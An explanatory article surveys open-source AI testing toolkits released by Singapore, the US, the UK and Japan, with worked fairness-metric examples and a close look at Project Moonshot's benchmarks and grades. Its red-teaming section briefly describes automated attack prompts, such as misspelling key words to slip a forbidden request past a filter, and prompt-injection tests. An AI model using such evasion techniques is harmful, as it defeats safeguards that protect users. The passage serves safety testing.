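# Open-source AI testing toolkits released by governments

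## What government AI testing toolkits do and where they came from

An AI testing toolkit is software that runs tests on an AI system, records the results and usually produces a report. Companies and academic groups publish many of them, and in recent years a few governments have written their own and released the source code for anyone to run or change. Singapore has two. AI Verify tests systems that predict or classify, and Project Moonshot tests products built around large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes Dioptra, which measures how much attacks degrade a model. The US Department of Defense has a set of testing libraries called JATIC. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) has the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, and Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a toolkit for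 language models.

### How a test run works

The tester first connects the toolkit to the system. For a commercial language model, this requires little more than the model's name and an access key. The toolkit then sends the system a set of inputs, collects and scores the outputs, saves the details to a log, and builds a summary from that log.

The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* includes a short example. The dataset is a table of short stories, each with a question and the expected answer. The stories follow the Sally-Anne test, which assesses whether a person can infer that others hold false beliefs. In one story, Noah leaves the patio, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the question is where Hannah will look for it. Inspect prompts the model being tested to reason step by step, has it criticise its own answer, and passes the result to a model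 that compares it with the expected answer. To repeat the test on another company's model, the tester changes one argument in the command.

Much of the doubt about results comes from scoring. The evaluator, which judges whether an output passes, can be a person, a rule or another model (an LLM judge). A rule that looks for the word "pantry" takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time, but it becomes unreliable when a right answer can take many forms. An LLM judge can assess free text, but it has its own biases and some randomness. A task force of companies that tried out the Japanese toolkit raised this problem in its study report, Japan AISI's *AI セーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書* (2026), and proposed combining several judges. It also noted that a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a single attempt per question can mislead.

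### What the tests cover

A run like the one above is a technical test, which runs the system on data and computes a score. Some toolkits add process checks, which are questions about how an organisation built or governs its system, answered with documents as evidence. One check in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* is whether a company has an in-house policy on what it tells consumers about its AI system, and the evidence is the policy document. At release, Japan's toolkit had 258 questions to put to the AI system and 92 for the people responsible for it. A policy document proves that a policy exists but not that the chatbot follows it, and testing the chatbot with prompts won't show who in the company answers for a mistake.

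Testers also have to decide how much of a product to test. Companies rarely deploy a bare model and instead build an LLM application, which adds its own instructions, data sources and filters. The Japanese task force warned that testing the model alone misses failures that start in the documents the application retrieves, the external tools it runs or the access permissions it holds. Testing the whole application involves more components and more work, and task force members wanted guidance on where they could reasonably stop. Ready-made tests may not exist for whole applications. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, gave two examples that no off-the-shelf benchmark fits: an AI agent that decides whether a customer's insurance dispute is valid, and an in-car assistant that helps drivers navigate.

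A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs, so testers can use it to compare two systems, or one system before and after a change. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. Its results depend much more than a benchmark's on who is attacking and how hard they try. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red teaming from its best-practice document for evaluations but notes that some of it can be automated, such as tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The network also excludes most problems specific to AI agents, which are systems that use a model to take actions with tools over several steps.

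Toolkits increasingly include both methods because benchmarks alone miss some risks. The Japanese companies observed that a fixed dataset cannot catch a risk its writers did not foresee, and that single questions miss attacks that unfold over a long conversation.

### Why a government would write one

The most general reason is a lack of testing methods. As late as early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". *AI Safety Institute Launches AI Model Safety Testing Tool Platform* (Wodecki, 2024) reported that developers lacked safety testing tools and gave one exception, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons had unveiled the month before. The companies in the Japanese task force wanted public bodies to supply standard methods, reference code and, in particular, test data in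 Japanese that reflects Japanese circumstances. The need for such data is a good argument for state involvement, since foreign vendors have little reason to build it.

Capacity is another problem, because someone has to keep following new attacks, writing test data, running the tests and fixing the system. Task force members said that service providers tend to lack the staff and budget for this, and that companies tend not to share what they learn. The members included NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Microsoft, so their views may not fully reflect the position of small firms. But if companies of that size find the burden heavy, a firm with no testers is unlikely to manage better. The UK government reported in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) that smaller firms selling AI testing and auditing struggle to attract and keep skilled people.

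A shared toolkit could also give companies and regulators the same measures. Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information promised developers "a common basis to declare results" when it launched AI Verify (*Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, 2022). Japanese companies said they do not know how much testing would satisfy a customer, an auditor or an authority. All four outside experts the task force interviewed, most of them lawyers, thought a public tool could serve as an external yardstick for how much testing is enough.

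Governments also buy AI, and they need a way to check sellers' claims. NIST's *Dioptra* page lists "acquisition" as one use of the software, along with development and auditing.

Another argument for government testing is independence. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they design tests for their own products, as do outside testers who depend on AI companies' fees. A public body has less of this conflict and can work with classified information, which matters for tests about weapons. In *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, the US telecommunications agency NTIA similarly wanted the federal government to be able to run evaluations itself as a backstop, because evaluators might be too few, under-resourced or insufficiently independent.

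### The case for leaving it to others

Critics of state-built tools argue that AI expertise lies mostly outside government. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman observe that the people who understand AI best are overwhelmingly those who build and sell it, while government institutions adapt slowly. Thurnherr and colleagues add that development inside government is expensive and does nothing to encourage a market of independent test developers. Start-ups can also try methods that may fail, while agencies are cautious with public money. A market already exists in Britain, where the UK government counted more than 524 companies in an AI assurance sector that added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024.

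The Japanese task force asked for standard methods but also warned that uniform standards could make tests less effective. NIST has moved somewhat away from uniform testing. Its latest draft gives organisations a structure for building their own evaluations instead of one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

The size of the private market is weak evidence that private tools are good enough. The same UK roadmap described the quality of the sector's products as unclear, and cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. That figure doesn't favor government tools either, since a bad metric may spread further if it is released under a government's name.

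The objections about cost and expertise apply mainly to governments that write the test questions, expected answers and scoring rules themselves. They are weaker against software that other people can fill with their own tests. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that public institutes publish more tools like Inspect to make it easier for private evaluators to start. On this evidence, the case for shared software is stronger than the case for state-written question sets, except for tests the market will not produce, such as those that draw on secret information.

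### Standards, certification and accreditation

A score from a toolkit has no official standing by itself. Standards, certification and accreditation can give a test or a tester that standing. A standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements or methods. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI. Certification formally states that a system or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation formally recognises that a testing or certifying firm is competent within a stated scope, but does not assess any particular AI system. The UK government describes a pilot that involves all three, in which the national accreditation service, UKAS, assesses whether certifying firms are competent to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

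Toolkit publishers have been fairly open about their tools' limits. When Singapore launched AI Verify, it said the toolkit did not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system was safe or free of bias. Japan AISI sets no pass mark and intends its scores mainly for comparing a system before and after a change.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in 2023, is a voluntary guide for managing the risks of AI. Japan AISI treats it as typical of an American preference for voluntary, documented practice over legislation, in contrast to the European Union's binding AI Act. NIST considers an AI system trustworthy if it gives valid results reliably and safely, withstands attacks and faults, protects privacy, limits harmful bias, and is open enough for people to understand its outputs and hold someone accountable for them. Testing belongs to the framework's Measure function,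 which NIST's Dioptra software supports by helping users assess, analyse and track a system's potential benefits and harms. In July 2024 NIST added a companion for generative AI that covers 12 risks and recommends more than 200 actions, according to SC Media.

### Which came first

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Dioptra, public pre-release (United States) |
| 25 May 2022 | AI Verify, pilot version (Singapore) |
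| 7 June 2023 | AI Verify, source code opened |
| 10 May 2024 | Inspect (United Kingdom) |
| 31 May 2024 | Project Moonshot, open beta (Singapore) |
| 26 July 2024 | Dioptra, full release |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Evaluation Environment (Japan) |

Work on Dioptra began earlier than its row suggests. NIST dates its record of *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) to June 2021, but a spokesperson told SC Media that open-source development began in 2022 and that the software stayed in an alpha "pre-release" state until July 2024.

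Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, released Inspect in 2024. The UK government's announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), called it the first AI safety testing platform from a state-backed body to be "released for wider use". That claim is wrong as worded, because two Singaporean public bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission, had already developed AI Verify, which included safety tests and whose code had been open for eleven months. Dioptra had been public even longer, though only as a pre-release.

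The dates do support a narrower claim, that Inspect was the first of the releases in the table for language models, three weeks ahead of Moonshot. AI Verify's technical tests could not handle language models, a gap that JST, Japan's science and technology agency, gives as the background to Moonshot, and NIST originally built Dioptra for image classifiers. The *Inspect* page on the European Commission's Interoperable Europe portal makes a broader claim, presenting the software as the first open-source AI evaluation tool of any kind, which AI Verify alone disproves.

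The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* package is a Python library intended for researchers and developers who can write code. Its tests range from single questions to long tasks in which an AI agent browses the web, edits files or runs programs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent's code away from the tester's machine. Testers can set which of the agent's actions need approval, and can give a person the same computing task for comparison. The package comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and other developers can add their own components. The institute still updates it often, and released *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) on 26 September 2026 under the permissive MIT licence, still labelled "beta".

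## AI Verify, Singapore's toolkit for prediction and image models

AI Verify is the name of both a testing framework and a software toolkit, which a company can use together or separately. The AI Verify Testing Framework is a document that lists process checks under 11 principles. The checks cover topics from staff training to plans for switching a system off. The AI Verify toolkit runs technical tests on a model, stores the company's answers to the process checks, and combines the test results and answers in a report. Its technical tests cover only three of the principles (fairness, explainability and robustness) and work only on models that take tabular data or images as input.

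### How the framework is built

For each principle, the AI Verify Foundation sets out the outcomes that a company should achieve, the processes for achieving them, and the evidence that the company followed those processes. The eight principles without technical tests in the toolkit are transparency, reproducibility, safety, security, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth, which includes social and environmental well-being.

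AI Verify's fairness principle is that AI should not discriminate against people or groups in unintended and inappropriate ways. For a bank that uses a model to approve loans, one outcome under this principle is that the bank defines its "sensitive features", the personal characteristics it must not discriminate on, in line with the law and its own values. The process is to identify those features and, where feasible, the privileged and unprivileged groups for each. The evidence is an internal document that records them. The framework's examples of sensitive features are religion, nationality, birthplace, gender and race, and it refers the bank to national rules such as Singapore's guidelines on fair employment or the UK's Equality Act. The bank then marks the check "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation.

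Nearly all the checks work this way. Of the 102 that apply to predictive systems, only three call for a score from a testing tool, one each for explainability, robustness and fairness. A few others involve some testing, but a record of it is enough. For example, a company that buys its model from a vendor should check the vendor's accuracy claim on its own test data, but it only needs to provide a document showing that it did so.

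### From model file to report

A user of the toolkit starts by designing the final report. According to AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, the user lays out pages from ready-made parts, such as a bar chart of fairness results or a pie chart of completed safety checks, or picks a template. The report's design determines which tests and checks the user has to complete, and the toolkit requests only the files needed for those.

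The user then supplies a model and a dataset. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Introduction*, the model can be a single saved file, a pipeline that also prepares the data, or a connection to a model running elsewhere. The tests are "black-box", which means the toolkit feeds data to the model and analyses the output without examining the model's internal workings. Data scientists can run the tests from the command line and upload the results to a web portal, where compliance staff fill in the process checks and produce a PDF. All of this can be done on the company's own premises, so a bank, for example, need not give its model or its customers' records to anyone else.

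The models must be supervised, meaning they are trained on examples with known answers. They can sort cases into two or more classes, such as "will repay" and "will default", or predict a number, such as a house price.

### What the fairness test computes

For a model that sorts people into classes, the toolkit compares predictions with the correct answers and calculates several rates for each group. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Metrics Toolbox for Classification* covers eight measures of parity (equality between groups) based on right and wrong predictions, and two that compare how many people in each group get a favourable prediction. For models that predict numbers, the framework lists parity of average error instead.

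Suppose a lender's model has assessed 200 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and half of each group is creditworthy. The model approves 90 of the 100 creditworthy applicants in group A and 35 of the 50 in group B. The true positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model approves, which is 90/100 = 0.90 for group A and 35/50 = 0.70 for group B. The gap is 0.20, and the ratio is 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. The model rejects 30% of creditworthy applicants in group B, three times the 10% it rejects in group A.

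That does not yet cover the applicants who are not creditworthy. Suppose the model approves 10 of the 100 such applicants in group A and 15 of the 50 in group B.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (approved, out of the creditworthy) | 90/100 = 0.90 | 35/50 = 0.70 |
| False positive rate (approved, out of those not creditworthy) | 10/100 = 0.10 | 15/50 = 0.30 |
| Positive predictive value (creditworthy, out of the approved) | 90/100 = 0.90 | 35/50 = 0.70 |
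| Approval rate (approved, out of all applicants) | 100/200 = 0.50 | 50/100 = 0.50 |

The lender approves both groups at the same rate, but it treats group B worse by true positive rate because it approves a smaller share of that group's creditworthy applicants. The false positive rate is harder to interpret. Uncreditworthy applicants in group B get loans three times as often as those in group A, which helps those who wanted the money but harms those who then default. The model is less accurate for group B, but its two kinds of error cancel out in the approval rate.

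The lender could lower the approval threshold for group B until 90% of its creditworthy applicants got loans. But the lender would then also approve at least as many uncreditworthy applicants as before, and the approval rates would no longer match.

A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily remove the conflict. Suppose the model approves 90% of creditworthy applicants and 10% of the rest in both groups, but group B now has 50 creditworthy applicants and 150 others. The model approves 45 of the 50 and 15 of the 150. True and false positive rates are now equal across the groups, but only 45 of the 60 approved applicants in group B are creditworthy, or 0.75, against 0.90 in group A. The approval rate is 0.30 in group B and 0.50 in group A. Unless the model makes no mistakes, a difference in the underlying rate of creditworthiness will produce a gap between the groups on at least one measure.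 In its guide to the measures, the AI Verify Foundation counts more than 20 in the literature and acknowledges that no system can satisfy all of them together.

### Who chooses the measure

Under the framework, the owner of the AI system chooses which measure to use. The toolkit includes a decision tree for this choice, which the Foundation adapted from one in Aequitas, an open-source tool for auditing bias. The user answers three questions: whether fairness in this case is about equal representation, wrong predictions or correct predictions; whose treatment matters most; and whether the final decision depends heavily on the model. In the Foundation's example, an employer screening job applicants cares about correct predictions, is most concerned that qualified people get the job, and has a human make the final decision. These answers lead to parity of true positive rates. With the loan figures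 above, the same answers would reveal the gap of 0.20, while answering "equal representation" would lead to measures of how many people the model approves.

The software picks a fairness measure only by looking up the one that matches the user's values. AI Verify Foundation's *9 select fairness metrics using fainess tree* says the user must also name the qualified and unqualified groups and write down reasons for each answer. The written reasons are a useful but limited safeguard. An auditor can challenge them, but a data scientist can run the test, see every measure, and only then answer the questions for the report. The portal also has a button for resetting the answers.

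The guide contains errors that could mislead someone choosing a measure. It swaps the definitions of two error rates, giving the false negative rate as the share of wrong predictions among people who are actually negative and the false positive rate as the share among people who are actually positive. It also defines "equal selection parity" by the number of favourable predictions instead of the rate. For the lender above, this produces a large gap, 100 approvals against 50, only because twice as many people in group A applied.

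Even a well-chosen measure has limits. The toolkit reports one figure per group with no margin of error, and figures for small groups are unreliable. With 100 creditworthy applicants in one group and 50 in the other, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.20 runs from 0.06 to 0.34. The test also takes the "correct answers" as given, but a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and the data may repeat biases from past decisions. Finally, group averages can hide unequal treatment of individuals. The framework includes a check on whether a decision would change if only a person's sensitive feature changed, but the evidence for this check is a document, and the toolkit's standard fairness test does not measure such changes.

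### Explaining a prediction

The toolkit has three explainability tests, all for tabular data. Each estimates how a model's inputs, which data scientists call features, affect its predictions.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. For a model's prediction, the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. The Shapley values of all the features add up to exactly that difference, as MathWorks, a maker of mathematical software, notes.

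Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 50% chance of repaying and one particular applicant 80%. Knowing only her income would raise the estimate to 70%, and knowing only her credit history would raise it to 65%. Income therefore adds 20 points if it comes first and 15 points (from 65% to 80%) if it comes after credit history. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 17.5 points. Credit history adds 15 or 10 points, so its Shapley value is 12.5, and the two values sum to the 30-point difference between her estimate and the average applicant's. With more features, the method averages over every possible order, which soon becomes too slow to calculate exactly, so software usually relies on approximations and samples.

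In AI Verify Foundation's *SHAP Toolbox*, users can choose a "global" explanation, which covers the whole dataset, or a "local" one, which explains a single case. The toolkit picks that case at random, so the local option, as documented, doesn't help a customer who wants to know why a bank refused her. The example command in AI Verify's package, also called *SHAP Toolbox*, uses 25 rows of credit data to establish the average and 25 as the cases to explain. That is enough for a demonstration, but a user who copies the command unchanged could get noticeably different values from another 25 rows.

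A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction moves as one feature changes. To draw one for income, the software sets every applicant's income to 3,000 dollars, leaves their other features unchanged, and averages the predictions. It then repeats this at 4,000, 5,000 and so on. This can produce implausible applicants, such as a retiree with a full-time manager's salary, and the model may behave strangely on them.

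Accumulated local effects avoid much of this problem by making only small changes. The software takes the applicants whose income lies between, say, 3,000 and 3,200 dollars, changes each income from 3,000 to 3,200, and averages the change in the prediction. It repeats this for each interval and adds up the averages. The toolkit plots the result as a line graph for each feature.

All three methods describe only the model, so they can show that a lending model relies heavily on postcodes, but not whether postcodes stand in for ethnicity or whether relying on them is justified. The Foundation accepts in its framework that it may be impossible to explain why an opaque model produced a particular output, in which case a company may need other measures, such as clear accountability and open communication.

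### Robustness to attacks and bad weather

A robust model keeps working when its inputs are unusual or when somebody has tampered with them. The toolkit approaches this in two ways.

One test uses a "boundary attack", which adds enough random noise to an input to make the model misclassify it, then removes the noise bit by bit while keeping the model's answer wrong. The result is a misclassified input that is close to the original. The attack needs only the model's answers, so it works on any kind of model. The toolkit reports accuracy on the original and altered data, and how many inputs it could and could not alter.

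This test is poorly suited to tabular models. AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox* says that the algorithm was adapted from work on images, is "not well-tested" on tables, and gives results there that users should interpret with caution. Yet AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists the boundary attack as the only method for tabular data. A photograph with random noise added is still a photograph, but adding noise to a loan application can produce a negative age or an income that no one earns. A model's mistake on such an input is little evidence of how it will treat real applicants.

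The score is also hard to interpret. Since the attack keeps only noise that fools the model, low accuracy on the altered data is close to guaranteed whenever the attack succeeds. The amount of noise the attack needed would be more informative, because a model that fails after a tiny change is more vulnerable than one that fails only after a large change, but the documented output does not include it.

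The image test is easier to trust. The toolkit damages the test images in 19 ways, at five levels of severity each, and measures the model's accuracy every time. AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox* sorts the damage into four groups: random noise, blur, digital changes such as compression or altered brightness, and weather (rain, fog and snow). A line chart shows how quickly accuracy falls as the damage gets worse. A company that makes cameras for delivery vehicles could see that its model copes with rain but fails in moderate fog. However, the test uses simulated weather and doesn't cover deliberate tampering or objects that were missing from the test images.

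### Version 2.0 and Veritas

Version 2.0 brought the current image corruption test, support for image models built with the PyTorch software, and a simpler portal. Users can also install each test as a package without the rest of the toolkit. The piwheels package listing *aiverify-shap-toolbox* (2024) shows a pre-release of one of these packages dated 6 November 2024.

The largest addition was Veritas, a separate open-source toolkit for financial firms from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. The AI Verify Foundation, the Monetary Authority and Resaro, an AI testing company, merged it into AI Verify. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Veritas, AI Verify, and Beyond*, a Resaro manager showed at the launch event that setting up the software now took two lines of code and under two minutes, down from 15 minutes. Veritas also has its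 own process checklists.

AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit* does more than the general fairness test. In its credit-scoring example, the user names sex and marital status as the protected features and enters settings for whom fairness should protect and how much is at stake. The software calculates all its fairness measures and highlights one as the most important, choosing it automatically if the user has not. It then shows how much accuracy the lender would give up for more fairness, which features contribute most to the bias, and the effects of several corrections, such as giving some training examples more weight or changing the approval threshold. Other examples cover marketing calls and decisions on whether to offer insurance.

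One of the settings is a fairness threshold, set to 80 in the example. It may work like the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in American employment law, under which one group's rate should be at least 80% of another's. If so, the ratio of 0.78 in the loan example would fall just short. The threshold is the closest thing to a pass mark in the toolkit, but the user chooses it.

### Generative AI and the number of checks

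On 29 May 2025 the AI Verify Foundation released a version of the framework that also covers generative AI, but the toolkit's technical tests did not change to match. The new framework refers companies to Project Moonshot for scores on language models.

The 2025 document contains 112 checks, of which 94 apply to both predictive and generative AI, 8 only to predictive systems and 10 only to generative ones. New checks include whether a company tells users when they are dealing with an AI system, runs benchmarks and red teaming, reassesses risks after adapting a model, traces where generated content came from, and looks for personal information in outputs. Five of the eight checks for predictive systems alone concern fairness, including one on consulting affected communities about what fairness means. That consultation seems no less necessary for a chatbot than for a lending model, although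 a broader check on gathering outside feedback applies to both.

The AI Verify Foundation's publications give different totals for the number of checks. The toolkit's documentation gives 85, while the numbers on the current website add up to 106. The breakdown in the Foundation's *8. Complete Process Checklist* helps explain the difference.

| Principle | Toolkit | 2025 document, predictive AI | 2025 document, generative AI | Website |
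|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| Explainability | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reproducibility | 15 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Security | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Robustness | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Fairness | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Data governance | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Human agency and oversight | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Inclusive growth and well-being | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
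| **Total** | **85** | **102** | **104** | **106** |

The website's figures are most likely based on the generative AI version of the document, with some items moved or added. They match that version for seven of the 11 principles, and the software the website offers for recording process checks is only for generative AI. The toolkit's 85 checks are probably the list from before the 2025 update. If so, a company that fills in the toolkit's built-in checklist is using an older list that is shorter than the one the Foundation now publishes and has half as many checks on accountability.

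### Self-assessment without a pass mark

A company can run the toolkit on its own model with its own data, and mark its own process checks. No score counts as a failure. A report produced this way arguably proves little, since a company with a poor system could publish one that looks much like a careful company's.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, a leaflet about the first version, presents the software as a way to verify a system's claimed performance and rules out a pass or fail result. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), says the two Singaporean agencies behind AI Verify opened the code to everyone in the hope that testers around the world would gradually settle on workable standards for each industry and use. The agencies also allowed third parties to do the testing,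 to build trust.

This is a good defence of having no pass mark. To set one, the government would have to choose a fairness measure, and the loan example shows that the same model can be perfectly equal on one measure and clearly unequal on another. A gap that is tolerable in a system that recommends films may be unacceptable in one that grants loans, so a single threshold would be arbitrary. Companies might also aim for the threshold instead of fixing the problems that matter most in their own systems.

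The response to concerns about self-assessment is weaker, because AI Verify allows outside testers but does not require companies to hire them. The company still chooses the test data, the fairness measure and the pages that go into the report, and it can mark an inconvenient check as not applicable. The framework recommends that the people who review a model be different from those who train and deploy it, but they can all work for the same company.

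How much a report proves therefore depends on what else the company discloses. An auditor with the model and the data can rerun the tests, because the code is public, and can ask for the document behind every "Yes". A customer with only the PDF knows the scores on data the company selected. That still gives the customer more to question than a general promise of fairness would, particularly if the report explains why the company chose one measure over another.

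## Project Moonshot, Singapore's toolkit for language-model applications

Project Moonshot is an open-source toolkit for testing large language models and the applications built on them. IMDA launched it as an open beta in May 2024, and the AI Verify Foundation has developed it since. Moonshot runs benchmarks, provides tools for red teaming, and can turn a benchmark score into a grade from A to E. Four of its ready-made sets of tests follow the Starter Kit for LLM applications, Singapore's voluntary guide to testing methods.

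### Why AI Verify was not enough

IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* says that AI Verify cannot test generative AI. One reason is that AI Verify usually loads a saved model file. A company that builds a chatbot on a commercial model has no such file, because the model runs on the vendor's computers and the company only sends text to the vendor and gets text back.

AI Verify can connect to a model running elsewhere, but its tests are hard to apply to a chatbot because they compare a predicted class or number with the correct answer. If a customer asks whether she can return opened headphones, the chatbot could word a right or wrong answer in countless ways. Singapore needed a tool that could evaluate free text and test the finished application as well as the model inside it.

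### How Moonshot builds a test

Moonshot stores its test materials separately from the software that runs them, in a collection that AI Verify Foundation's *moonshot-data* describes. Each test consists of small files, so a tester can change the questions without changing the scoring.

A connector is the code that sends a prompt to the system and collects the reply. Moonshot has ready-made connectors for OpenAI, Anthropic, Together and Hugging Face, which need only an access key from the tester. A connector saved with its key and settings is called an "endpoint". According to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety*, an IMDA official said at the launch that organisations need only connect the toolkit to their applications and choose the criteria. However, connecting an application on a company's own server requires a programmer to write a connector, though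 this probably doesn't take long.

A dataset is a list of inputs, each paired with the correct answer if there is one. A question about Singapore's public housing has a correct answer, but many different replies to a request for help with a burglary would be acceptable. A prompt template can add standard wording around each input, such as an instruction to complete a sentence.

A metric is the rule for scoring the replies. It may count correct answers, measure how many words a reply shares with a reference answer, or pass the reply to a classifier or an LLM judge. Singapore's Government Technology Agency contributed a tool that recognises vulgar terms in Singlish, the local form of English.

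A recipe is a test that combines at least one dataset with a metric, and a cookbook is a set of recipes on one theme. AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot* gives the example of a recipe that tests for toxic language, with a dataset of toxic phrases, a template that asks the system to complete the sentence, and a toxicity classifier as the metric. Users can write their own recipes and cookbooks. AI Verify Foundation's *Choosing Relevant Tests* explains that testers select the relevant cookbooks in the web interface and see how many prompts each system will receive. They can reduce the number before starting.

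After the run, Moonshot produces a browser-based report with charts and a data file that logs each prompt, response and evaluation. Managers will probably read the report, but an auditor would learn more from the data file, because it shows which responses failed and lets the auditor check whether the evaluator was right.

### Red teaming

For red teaming, Moonshot has an interface where a tester can send prompts to several systems at once and compare the replies. The tester can add earlier conversation to each prompt, which matters for attacks that build up gradually. Attack modules automate some of the work by generating hostile prompts, some with fixed algorithms and others with a language model. An algorithm might, for example, misspell the key words in a forbidden request to get it past a filter.

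Private developers have released open-source tools for the same job. Nvidia's garak scans a model with a large library of attack prompts and uses detectors to flag replies that indicate a weakness. Microsoft's PyRIT is for security specialists who want to program their own attacks, including ones that take several turns. Like Moonshot, both keep the connection, the attack and the scoring in separate parts that users can replace. Moonshot differs mainly in its intended audience, which AI Verify Foundation describes as developers, compliance teams and the owners of AI systems. This audience helps explain the web interface, the letter grades and the cookbooks tied to a government guide, none of which a security specialist particularly needs.

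### What the ready-made cookbooks contain

The four cookbooks for the Starter Kit cover hallucination (false or invented statements), undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to defeat an application's safeguards. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists these tests, as of February 2026:

| Cookbook | Test | Prompts | Type of answer and evaluator |
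|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | MMLU, general knowledge | 17,487 | Multiple choice |
| Hallucination | Facts About Singapore | 276 | True/false or multiple choice |
| Undesirable content | AILuminate, 12 categories of harm or risky advice | 900 | Free text, LLM judge (Llama Guard 2) |
| Undesirable content | Singapore Safety Questions | 59 | Free text, Llama Guard |
| Undesirable content | Real Toxicity Prompts | 198,884 | Free text, toxicity classifier |
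| Data disclosure | AILuminate, privacy | 100 | Free text, LLM judge (GPT-4o) |
| Adversarial prompts | CyberSecEval, prompt injections | 251 | Free text, LLM judge (GPT-4o) |

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, and CyberSecEval and Llama Guard come from Meta. Most of the tests are therefore existing benchmarks that Moonshot makes easier to run. Only 335 of the prompts are specifically about Singapore.

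The hallucination cookbook is a poor fit for many applications because it measures the underlying model's general knowledge more than whether the application sticks to its company's documents. Its MMLU questions cover subjects such as elementary mathematics, American history and law. An airline's chatbot could answer nearly all of them correctly and still invent a refund policy. A better-designed chatbot, instructed to discuss only flights, might refuse the history questions and get a low score as a result.

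### A data-disclosure run

AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows one complete run in the web interface, using the data-disclosure cookbook. The tester selects the endpoint for the application and enters its access key, then picks "Data Disclosure" from the list of Starter Kit tests. This cookbook needs an LLM judge, so the tester must also enter a key for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tester names the run, chooses how many of the prompts to send, and clicks "Run".

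Moonshot sends each prompt to the application and passes the reply to GPT-4o, which judges whether it is acceptable. A full run of 100 prompts therefore requires at least 100 calls to the application and 100 to GPT-4o. At the end, the application gets a grade (an A for the example application), and the tester can download the report or the data file.

That A is little evidence that the application protects its owner's secrets. The cookbook tests whether a system discloses information that people commonly consider sensitive, or helps someone obtain it without permission. One prompt might be a request for help reading a partner's private messages. But MLCommons wrote the prompts for use with any chatbot, so they can't cover the records that a bank or hospital has connected to its own chatbot. A bank's chatbot could refuse all 100 requests and still tell one customer another customer's balance.

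IMDA's guide, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), does not recommend a standard benchmark for data leakage, its term for this risk, because the right test depends on the sensitive data an application can reach. The guide is hard to reconcile with the cookbook unless testers treat the cookbook as a first check. The bank could use Moonshot's custom datasets instead. It could add invented customers to a test copy of its database, write prompts that try to extract their details, and check whether any of those details appear in the replies.

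The choice of judge also raises a privacy problem. If the application leaks a real customer's details during the test, Moonshot sends them to OpenAI for judging. Unlike AI Verify, this cookbook, as documented, cannot run entirely on a company's premises. Using invented records or a judge that the company runs itself would solve most of the problem. The Foundation has instructions for alternative connections to Llama Guard, the judge in some other cookbooks.

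### How a score becomes a grade

Grades make results easier to read. Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot to address LLM safety* presents this as one of Moonshot's aims, with results that even a non-technical user can understand. The author of a recipe can set a scale that divides scores from 0 to 100 into five bands, and a recipe without a scale produces no grade. The sample toxicity recipe has this scale, on which a lower score is better:

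| Score | Grade |
|---|---|
| 0–19 | A |
| 20–39 | B |
| 40–59 | C |
| 60–79 | D |
| 80–100 | E |

If the score is the percentage of toxic replies, an application that produces 19 toxic replies to 100 prompts gets an A, the same grade as one that produces none. A team could therefore cut toxic replies from 19 to 1 without improving its grade, while a drop from 20 to 19 would raise the grade from B to A even if it happened by chance. The bands also leave gaps, so a score of 19.5 falls between A and B unless the software rounds it.

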